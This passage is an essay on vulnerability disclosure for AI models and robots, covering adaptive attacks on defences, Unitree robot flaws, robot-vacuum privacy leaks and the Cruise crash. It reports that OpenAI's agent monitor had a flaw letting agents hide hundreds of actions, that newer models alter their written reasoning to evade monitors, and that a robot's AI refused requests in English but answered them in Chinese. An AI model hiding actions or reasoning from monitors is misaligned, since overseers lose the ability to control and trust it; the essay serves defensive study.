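Independent researchers usually have limited access to these models. Hall, Mundahl and Park point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. In response to the argument that companies must protect trade secrets, they note that computer security became more open despite similar objections, and that this does not seem to have crippled the industry. The comparison is imperfect because reading a published cipher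 does not give a competitor a cheap way to copy the whole product.

Developers could give selected evaluators more access than the public, but developers and evaluators disagree about what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that the information a laboratory treats as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

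### Defences that failed under informed testing

Testers need inside information because, without it, a weak defence can look strong. The standard example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Attackers usually fool an image classifier by following its gradients, which show how small changes to the image would change the result. Some defences made the gradients useless, so standard attacks failed and the classifier seemed robust. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. With attacks adapted to each design, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

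The designers had published these defences, so the concealment was in the mathematics and not in a withheld document. Publication let other people discover the problem quickly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did similar work on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testing twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

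OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. This helped the center's team understand how the system was built. The team later found two flaws that it first thought were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites.

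In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, see the internal code and documents of the system that monitors its own AI agents. Within three weeks the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The episode supports tiered access, because two trusted outsiders were enough to find the problem and attackers learned little from the summary.

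The same history is a reason for outsiders to test the defences around hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards cut the success rate of one kind of extraction attack from 54.0% to 0.2%. It rightly used attacks that adapt to the model's responses, but it ran the test itself.

### Why a learned weakness is hard to patch

The recovery of encrypted traces was largely an ordinary software problem, and coordinated disclosure worked about as well as it does for a web browser. The researchers reported the problem to the three companies in July 2026, the companies changed their systems, and by August the attacks no longer worked. The security firm Xint then found another route that OpenAI's changes had missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI closed it on 23 October, three days before Xint published, and paid the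 firm $6,000.

A programmer can fix a flaw of this kind by finding the faulty step, changing it and checking that the rest of the program still works. But when a model has learned to respond badly to certain inputs, the cause is spread across billions of weights, and usually nobody can say which ones to change. The developer can train the model on examples of the failure or add a filter, but a slightly different input may still get through.

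Such measures can still help substantially. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a late 2025 announcement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. However, every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

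A new model can also be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

Hall and colleagues see other difficulties in applying ordinary disclosure rules to AI. When a researcher finds that a model can leak its training data, it is unclear whether to tell the developer, the owner of the data, the people it describes or all of them, and their interests may conflict. Publishing the measure a developer optimises for can make it easier to game and the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this in security. They also mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI, since biological vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. Biologists can't patch the human body, so they have more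 reason to keep dangerous details private.

Coordinated disclosure and Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally both depend on a repair existing by the time the public hears about the flaw. A learned weakness may never be repaired, and a published method of exploiting it may help attackers for as long as the model is in use. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but not to hide that the weakness exists. Radboud University warned building managers about the MIFARE card months before it published the details, and they could act on the warning. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its email could also act on such a warning.

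### Does a robot's log resemble a reasoning trace?

If a robot's log were as useful to competitors as a reasoning trace, its maker would have the same reason to hide it. The log in Temel's warehouse example starts from a measurement, a laser scan, while a language model generates its trace as text that may leave out what determined the answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it.

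Newer models also have more control over what they write when they reason. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra changed its written reasoning when told to in 60.9% of tests, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions.

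Reading a model's reasoning trace still often helps with monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But in one British simulation, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records the test included.

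An unreliable reasoning trace can still be valuable to a competitor. A competitor training a student model needs steps that lead to good answers, whereas an investigator needs the steps that led to one particular answer. The competitor also needs far more data. The campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges, while an investigator may need only the few minutes before an accident. Even the developer of a language model could therefore give an investigator the trace of one incident without giving away a training set.

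Thousands of hours of complete logs from a robot fleet could help a rival train its own machines. Many robots learn by imitation from recordings that pair camera images with the matching motor commands, and a complete log of a working robot is such a recording. OpenMind's robots, whose AI modules exchange messages in plain language, produce something even closer to a reasoning trace. An investigator could learn a lot from a short record of distances, speeds and commands around a single collision, which would be of little use to a rival.

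## Unitree's robots and the flaws that secrecy hid

Unlike a company that sells access to a language model, a robot maker has to give customers the product and most of the software that runs it. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, sells affordable robots, including the Go1 and Go2 robot dogs and the G1 humanoid. In 2025, independent researchers took the robots apart and discovered several things that Unitree's documentation had left out.

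### What the researchers found

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre studied the Go1 and its firmware, the software stored on the robot. They found that every time the robot started, it launched CloudSail, a remote-access service that opened a tunnel through the owner's firewall. Anyone with the right digital key could use the tunnel to take complete control of the robot and reach other machines on its network, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). Unitree's documentation did not mention the service or offer a way to opt out. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions of the robot, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, had the service.

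Remote access can be a normal maintenance tool. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree defended it as a common feature of many robots, while the US congressman John Moolenaar called the backdoor an intentional breach of national security. Buyers could not judge between these accounts because they did not know the remote access service was there. Listing it in the manual would have weakened security little, since an attacker still needed the key, and owners who didn't want the service could have switched it off.

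The Go2 had more flaws. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ten vulnerabilities. The researchers recorded the robot's Bluetooth and network traffic, took apart the code of its phone app, tested Unitree's cloud service and probed the robot's ports. During setup, the app sends the owner's Wi-Fi password to the robot over Bluetooth, encrypted with a key that is stored in the app and identical for every Go2. Anyone who extracts the key can read that exchange for any Go2 and impersonate the owner's app. The researchers could also copy the robot's entire firmware over USB without a password and write a modified version back.

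Most of the ten flaws are ordinary mistakes in connected devices. Only one concerns the AI model, which refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese. Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that the main risks come from the system around the model. They also think other makers' robots share these weaknesses, but they tested only one product.

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, examined its files, and monitored its programs and network connections while it ran. Unitree had protected the robot's configuration files, which control the programs it starts, with its own two-layer encryption scheme. One layer used a well-known cipher with the same key on all G1s, and a search for patterned keys found that key in less than 0.02 seconds. The other layer depended on identifiers from each robot's hardware, and Mayoral-Vilches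 failed to reconstruct it in more than 500 attempts.

So the secret scheme partly worked, but it did not hide what the robot was doing. Mayoral-Vilches read messages on the robot before it encrypted them for transmission and found that the G1 sent a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds, without giving notice, requesting consent or offering a way to opt out. The encrypted configuration files also prevented owners from changing or disabling the connections, so in this respect the scheme restricted customers more than it hindered the analyst.

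The report overstates what the robot sent. Its abstract says that the data included audio and video, but the captured messages list battery voltages, joint positions, running programs and memory use. The G1's microphones, camera and video-streaming software show only that it could send audio and video. The report counts 187,378 bytes in ten minutes for the main server, or about 2,500 bits per second, which is far too little for ordinary video. It also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second, roughly 400 times higher, and the two figures cannot both be right.

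Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*. The captured messages look more like this description than like eavesdropping, although they include the position of every joint, which is more detailed than "basic" suggests. Mayoral-Vilches traced the data to servers in China, but Unitree said it went to Singapore or to servers in the customer's region.

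Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and the report recommends a kind of defensive AI that the company develops. Even so, the report rates the G1's security B+. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the robot's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. If they are right, Unitree's rivals may have worse flaws that nobody has published.

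### Why anyone with a robot can uncover its secrets

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme received a Go2 on 24 October 2025 and two days later had found a way to run commands on it with full control. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a week of work with one colleague in the colleague's home. If so small an effort can uncover a flaw, keeping it secret offers little protection against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. Recovering the Megamos car-key cipher from its chip would have cost about £50,000, whereas the cheapest Go1 cost $2,500 and the Go2's shared key was in a phone app.

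Hobbyists had already published tools for getting into Unitree's robots, and Laflamme's two-person team used them to install an older version of the firmware and log in. Each publication makes the next analysis easier, no matter who does it.

Most buyers, such as schools and police forces, also have physical access to the robot, but they are unlikely to have someone who can take the firmware apart, so they rely on the maker's documentation. Researchers told Unitree on Twitter in December 2023 that they suspected a backdoor in the Go1, and they published their proof in March 2025. During those fifteen months, a determined analyst could have found the tunnel, but a typical owner had no reason to look for it.

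A maker of expensive industrial robots may keep its secrets for longer because fewer researchers can get hold of its products. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, and Huang, Li and colleagues chose the Go2 partly for the same reason. But a lack of reported flaws in costlier robots may only mean that few outsiders have examined them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, had a control page with no login, so anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it.

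### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second discovery, which they named UniPwn. It was a flaw in the way Unitree's robots set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and it gave an attacker within radio range complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots share the flaw because Unitree derives the firmware for all its models from one codebase, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity agency.

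Shared keys make this worse. An attacker who takes one robot apart learns how to enter every robot with the same key, whereas separate keys would limit the attacker to that one robot.

A compromised robot can also attack nearby robots, since it carries a Bluetooth radio and can move around. Makris and Finisterre warned that UniPwn could spread this way without human help. Laflamme later showed an attack spreading from one robot to another through different flaws in the G1 EDU, the developers' version of the humanoid, but only between two robots in one room. Nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

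An attacker can also reach other robots through the maker's servers. When Laflamme examined the G1 EDU in 2026, each robot had its own key, but this gave little protection because Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Shark's robot vacuums had a similar flaw. Someone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same cloud region.

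Central services do make some repairs easier. The ownership check that Unitree added in July 2026 protected every G1 EDU without any action from owners, and Shark also fixed its flaw in the cloud. But Unitree's fix could not take back keys that someone had already collected, as Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) points out. The remaining flaws were in firmware, which Unitree has to update robot by robot.

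The update system may also be open to attack. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that would let an unauthorised person alter a firmware update that the robot would still accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products as of 26 February 2026.

### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre made the Go1 backdoor public on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day, reversing the usual order of coordinated disclosure. Unitree revoked the key on 23 March. In a statement reposted by TechBullion, it said that hackers had illegally obtained the key from an outside cloud provider and that the loss was unrelated to its own security management. That account does not explain why Unitree installed the service without telling buyers. Unitree also said that newer models used a more secure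 version and were unaffected. That may have been true of this flaw, but UniPwn affected those newer models six months later.

The researchers behind UniPwn first tried to report the flaw privately. They began contacting Unitree on 14 May 2025 through LinkedIn, GitHub and several email addresses, and the company created an address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree stopped replying in July and that the researchers published on 20 September, with the flaw still unfixed. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Unitree also stopped answering the G1 researchers after an initial exchange, according to Piacente (2026), in *Los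 robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*.

The company then became much easier to deal with. When Laflamme wrote on 29 October 2025, Unitree answered the next day. It opened a security response centre in November and released fixes for the Go2 in February 2026, shortly before Laflamme published. It also fixed the cloud service within about two months of the report on the G1 EDU flaws and paid a $5,000 bounty, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

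| Flaw | Unitree first heard | Details became public | Repairs and what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | December 2023, as a suspicion | March 2025 | Key revoked in March 2025; the tunnel software stays on the robots |
| UniPwn (Go2, B2, G1, H1) | May 2025 | September 2025; shared keys in July | Unitree announced most fixes in September 2025 |
| Laflamme's two Go2 flaws | October 2025 | February 2026 | Patches in version 1.1.13; one flaw will probably stay open on the EDU model |
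| G1 EDU takeover | About May 2026 | August 2026 | Cloud repair in July; firmware 1.5.5.0 in September reportedly blocks the attack |

Laflamme thinks Unitree was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. If so, publication improved how the company handled later private reports. The dates fit this explanation, but Unitree was also preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange at a valuation of about $7 billion, which alone would be a good reason to take security reports seriously.

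The attack details leaked briefly during private disclosure, more than three months before the patch. Laflamme had given Unitree a link to a confidential technical report, and in early November 2025 a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently by mistake, then deleted the post.

### When there is no patch

A skilled attacker can buy a robot and find its flaws, but many would-be attackers lack the skill. Publishing an attack method helps this second group most, and the method works until owners install a fix. Makris posted the shared Bluetooth keys on X in July 2025, two months before publishing the full research and before Unitree had announced any fix. Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally depends on makers fixing flaws promptly, which robot makers often fail to do.

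The best available figures come from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the database's 255 robot flaws (50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have unrecorded fixes, but the gap is large. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws over a network with no login and no mistake by the user. INCIBE published the Vision 60's flaws while reporting that no solution was available.

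Patches can also be slow to reach robots. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that Universal Robots fixed a critical flaw in its factory robots' software in 2026 but left customers to install the update. Factories may wait because updating a working robot can mean stopping production and retesting the robot. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave one flaw open in the Go2 EDU because that version is meant for developers. Publishing that flaw won't get it fixed, but it can lead a university to keep the robot off its main network.

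Someone who publishes a flaw in a component that several makers share exposes every robot that uses it, and some makers will patch much later than others or not at all. The G1, for example, uses a 2020 release of ROS 2, an open-source framework common in robotics, and support for that release ended in May 2023. A shared AI model could cause more trouble, because one trick for getting past its safety rules might work on every company's robots and be hard to block, although this remains a prediction.

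However, owners who know about a flaw can often protect themselves without a patch. AHA! explained how to disable the Go1's tunnel software, which matters because a new key would make the robots vulnerable again. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of robots affected by UniPwn to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) argues for publishing flaws for this reason when a maker fails to act. But Makris said the researchers got no reply when they tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police, which was testing a Go2, before going public.

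As with language models, when a flaw has no patch, there is reason to withhold the method of attack but not the warning. Researchers already make this distinction to some extent. Mayoral-Vilches withheld the method for gaining initial access to the G1, and the UniPwn demonstration only made a robot restart, although a competent attacker could have adapted it.

Nobody has shown how often attackers use published robot flaws. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies, found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, but it predates the public disclosure of UniPwn. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because if a robot keeps no useful record, its owner may mistake a successful attack for a malfunction.

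## Home robots whose records expose their owners

A robot that keeps a useful record can expose its owner. The argument from embodied AI assumes that a log of where people stood is fairly safe to disclose, which seems right for Temel's warehouse but may be wrong for a home, where the owner may want to keep exactly that information private. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, notes that an image can be harmless in a warehouse and highly sensitive in a hospital room or private home. Most known cases of this kind of exposure involve robot vacuums.

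### How the Roomba images reached social media

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures from Roomba vacuums had ended up on social media. A series of video stills showed a young woman on the toilet, and another image showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor with his face visible, according to extracts on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The vacuums were development versions of the Roomba J7 and had recorded the images in 2020 in the homes of employees and product testers.

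The reporter Eileen Guo traces how the images spread in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). The vacuums sent the images to the servers of their maker, iRobot. The company passed them to Scale AI, which hires gig workers to label objects in pictures so that a machine can learn to recognise them. Workers in Venezuela then posted some of the images in Facebook and Discord groups to ask each other about strange shapes in foreign homes. Journalists later received 15 of the images.

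iRobot had chosen to give Scale AI the images, and the workers who posted them broke confidentiality rules without meaning to violate anyone's privacy. Because no hacker was involved, an ordinary security test would probably have missed the problem. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that a security firm the foundation hired in 2022 found no issues with another model, the Roomba i3.

iRobot replied that the people in the images had signed consent agreements, and that the J-series vacuums it sells in shops immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. Nearly a dozen testers disputed the point about consent in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Their agreements allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but never said that other people would look at them. (iRobot said that tests involving image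 labelling had additional terms.) Like the owners of Unitree's G1, which sent out status reports unannounced, the testers could not object to something they did not know about. One tester who works in IT thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly, but still objected that a contractor had been able to export the data.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine's inquiries. By then it had shared more than 2 million images with the company, according to Security Intelligence, and nobody knows how many of them labellers copied.

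### Remote access to the DJI Romo

The Romo is a $2,000 vacuum with a camera and a microphone, made by the Chinese drone company DJI. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo with a games controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the digital token that proved he owned his vacuum, but the servers then treated him as the owner of about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

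Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter from The Verge, whose account appears in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Every three seconds, each vacuum sent a message with its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, what it had seen and the obstacles it had encountered. His laptop collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, and he could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country. Azdoufal said he had also been able to watch and listen through the vacuums and had tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration.

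DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January. It released an update on 8 February and a second on 10 February because the first had not reached all its servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, it had told The Verge that the problem was already solved. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It was more guarded in its earlier statement to The Verge, where it attributed nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

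Azdoufal posted about his discovery as he went along, without giving DJI much time to respond. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), the company later confirmed paying $30,000 to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email. His posts seem to have done little harm, because DJI could repair its servers without any action from owners. But the repair cannot recover a floor plan that someone has already copied, and that plan stays accurate for years because an owner can't change the layout of a home as easily as a stolen password.

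### What a stranger can learn

Other vacuums send similar information. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* reports that iRobot's privacy policy covers room names, floor types, detected objects, the robot's movements and Wi-Fi network details. Vladimir Zykov, a Russian technology editor, describes in m24.ru's *Аналитик Зыков* how burglars and voyeurs could use such data.

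| In the robot's record | What a stranger could learn |
|---|---|
| Map of the rooms | The size and layout of the home |
| Cleaning times and routes | The household's routine and, with other data, when it is out |
| Camera images | Faces, people undressed, valuables, the position of a safe |
| Room names and detected objects | That a child lives there, or that someone is ill |
| Internet address | The home's rough location |

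Buyers may not expect a home robot's records to expose them. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 users of smart home devices and chatbots, who compared home robots to those products. But a home robot can drive into a bedroom and measure it, which a smart speaker cannot do.

Entries that reveal little individually can reveal more together. Zykov points out that a cleaning schedule does not prove that a home is empty, but it helps a burglar who has other information. In *Position*, an essay on privacy in human-robot interaction, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that detects a specialised diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that its owner has diabetes. The diet could be a matter of taste and the monitor could belong to a visitor. The pen is already a strong hint, and the three together leave little doubt.

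Recording a robot's reasons can expose private information about the people it serves. If a robot declined to serve a sugary dessert because it had inferred that someone had diabetes, it would have to log the diagnosis to explain the decision, so the entry that best explained its conduct would also be the most sensitive.

A floor plan and a timetable help someone attack a home, though they mostly don't help anyone hijack the robot. The Roomba and Romo cases therefore don't show that records make robots themselves easier to attack. But an owner who had to choose would probably rather stop burglars from planning a visit than from hacking the vacuum.

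### Records without names or pictures

A maker could try to protect owners by removing names and images from the record and keeping only shapes and positions. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) tested this approach on 120 simulated household scenes. They trained attack programs on 80 scenes, used 20 to choose the best programs, and tested those on the remaining 20. The programs received only what a robot would pass on to a planner, a cloud service or a log. Xu and Ayday scored most attacks from 0 to 1, using a measure that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

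One such export was a map of the free floor space that named no objects. The best program could usually detect from the map alone whether the home contained privacy-sensitive objects, scoring 0.928, compared with 0.444 for always giving the most common answer. An earlier program that used only part of the information in the same map scored 0.405, so a company that tested its records with such a weak attack would have judged the map safe.

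Further changes to the records had mixed results:

| Change to the record | What attackers tried to infer | Score before | Score after | Effect on the robot's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove absolute position and scale from the floor map | Whether private objects are present | 0.928 | 0.412 | None measured |
| Round the positions and sizes of unlabelled obstacles | Type of each object | 0.704 | 0.556 | Collision-checking score fell from 1.000 to 0.950 |
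| Replace the name of the object to fetch with a region | Type of object | 1.000 | 0.077 | None measured |

Two of these changes appeared harmless in Xu and Ayday's tests, which measured the effect on the robot but not on an investigation. Both would make an investigator's work harder. A map without a scale cannot show how close the robot came to a person, and a log that gives only a region of the kitchen counter cannot show whether the robot was reaching for a spoon or a knife. Rounding, by contrast, made collision checks worse, and the attackers could still identify the type of room perfectly.

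Removing more information did not always give more privacy. In another test, the attackers had to match a distorted copy of a map to the right scene out of 20. They succeeded 53% of the time when the map lacked absolute position and scale, and 78% when it lacked all distances and showed only which places connected. In a second set of simulated houses, they did better with the first kind of map, at 57% against 50%. The exact scores mean little with only 20 test scenes and no physical robot, but they do show that a record without names or pictures can still identify a home and some of its contents.

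### What each remedy costs an investigation

If a home robot knocked its owner over, an investigator would want exact positions and times, the camera images and the robot's reasons for moving. A stalker or blackmailer who stole the record would want much the same information, so each detail that makes the record more useful as evidence also makes its theft more harmful. Makers also have commercial reasons to keep recordings, such as training robots. Developments Today's *Humanoid robotics has found a new kind of gig work* reports that the company Micro1 has hired thousands of people in more than 50 countries to film themselves doing chores, and sells the footage to robot makers for training.

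If records are stored on each robot, a thief can't take thousands of them from one server. DroneXL (2026) had praised DJI's Romo vacuum at its European launch for keeping room maps on the device, but the live camera feed still went through DJI's servers, and The Verge's reporter watched a vacuum generate a floor plan and transmit it to a stranger. Local storage helps only if the robot refuses strangers' requests for data. It also makes the investigator's work less convenient, and a fire, a guilty owner or a hijacker could destroy the only copy of the evidence.

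Deleting records quickly protects owners even if someone later breaks into the system. *Position* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on privacy in embodied AI, proposes storage rules that depend on where the robot is. In a park, the robot would keep its logs for debugging. In a private office it would encrypt them and keep them only for the session, and in a bathroom it would hold everything in temporary memory and wipe it as soon as the task ended. But a care robot may well injure someone while helping them out of the bath, and after the wipe nobody could tell whether the person fell or the robot pushed them. Quick deletion also helps an attacker who works slowly, like the enemy in FIRA's example who gradually retrains a drone. A maker could program the robot to stop deleting after a collision, but this would preserve the evidence only if the robot noticed that it had hit someone.

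Redaction removes sensitive details and keeps the rest. Fan and colleagues measured how well a robot navigates with redacted images. In simulated buildings where the robot had trained, strong pixelation lowered its success rate from 66% to 46%, and a score that also rewards short routes fell from 0.60 to 0.34. Milder pixelation lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. In unfamiliar buildings, the mild version raised the success rate from 51% to 59%, which suggests that small differences in these results are unreliable. Fan and colleagues did not measure how much the pixelation improved privacy. They also drove a small vehicle around a four-metre-square test area, where it followed rules such as pixelating its images before entering the study and staying out of the bedroom. This test showed that a robot can obey such rules, but it did not show how well the rules protect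 people.

A maker can avoid impairing the robot's navigation by giving it clear images and redacting only the stored copy. The investigator then cannot see what the robot saw, and other entries may still expose the owner. Fan and colleagues suggest that even if a robot blurs every face, a log of its frequent, precise movements to fetch anti-tremor medication could reveal Parkinson's disease.

Encryption with separately held keys hinders an investigation less, because it keeps the whole record. DJI already encrypted messages between the vacuum and its servers, but anyone the servers accepted could read them on arrival, so this did not stop Azdoufal. If each vacuum had encrypted its records with a key held only on its owner's phone, the 100,000 messages he collected would have been unreadable. Investigators would need the owner's cooperation, which could be a problem if the owner had caused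 the accident, died in it or lost the phone. Giving a second key to an independent body would address that, but thieves could target that body. Separate keys would not have protected the Roomba testers, because they had agreed to let iRobot use their images.

A maker could also keep the full record sealed and release only the relevant minutes after an incident. Investigators would get detailed evidence about the accident, and most households would never have to disclose anything. But this works only if someone notices the incident. A stranger who watches a family through their robot vacuum causes no collision, so nobody would ask to open the record. To find such intruders, a company needs a log of which accounts connected to which robots. DJI presumably used something similar to estimate how many people had exploited its flaw. Such a log contains very little about the inside of anyone's home,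 so a maker could keep it for years and check it every day while the camera images stay sealed.

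## Crash records withheld by Cruise and contested at Tesla

Keeping a record sealed until something goes wrong works only if its holder then hands it over. For a self-driving car, the holder is usually the company whose conduct is in question. On 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise held the car's video of the dragging, but the state agency that licensed the car learned about it from another government agency.

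The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) published with an engineering analysis by the consultants Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms.

### How the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side against her signal. She had walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver then fled.

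| Time relative to the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 seconds before | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
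| 1.83 seconds after | It sets off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The robotaxi could have missed her only by braking the moment she landed in its lane. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and remained stopped.

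The robotaxi moved because its software misclassified the collision. After a crash, the software could trigger either an emergency stop or a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car was hit. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one of the woman's legs, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and triggered the milder response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map.

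The software had also stopped reliably classifying the woman as a pedestrian before the impact. Exponent ruled this out as a reason for the dragging, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as a person. A camera on the left side filmed her legs the whole time, but the software never tracked them. The car stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning out of step with the others, which the software classified as a malfunction.

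A bystander's video could have shown the car moving again, but not that its software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise's engineers needed that information to fix the software.

The public copy of Exponent's analysis leaves out what Cruise considered confidential, including the software version and much of the detail about how the car detects a collision. A reader can still follow the events from the first impact to the cause of the dragging, so Cruise was able to publish a useful account of what one car did without revealing the car's design.

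### Who saw the video

Within minutes of the accident, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of this clip. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

By then Matthew Wood, an engineering director, had looked at data the car sent to Cruise's remote-assistance centre and told colleagues, at 3:45 a.m., that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met its regulators that day.

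Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging unless asked. One of its lawyers called the dragging the "biggest issue" while preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, but nobody from Cruise raised it at the meeting.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When Cruise supplied the full video |
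|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | Shown on 3 October |
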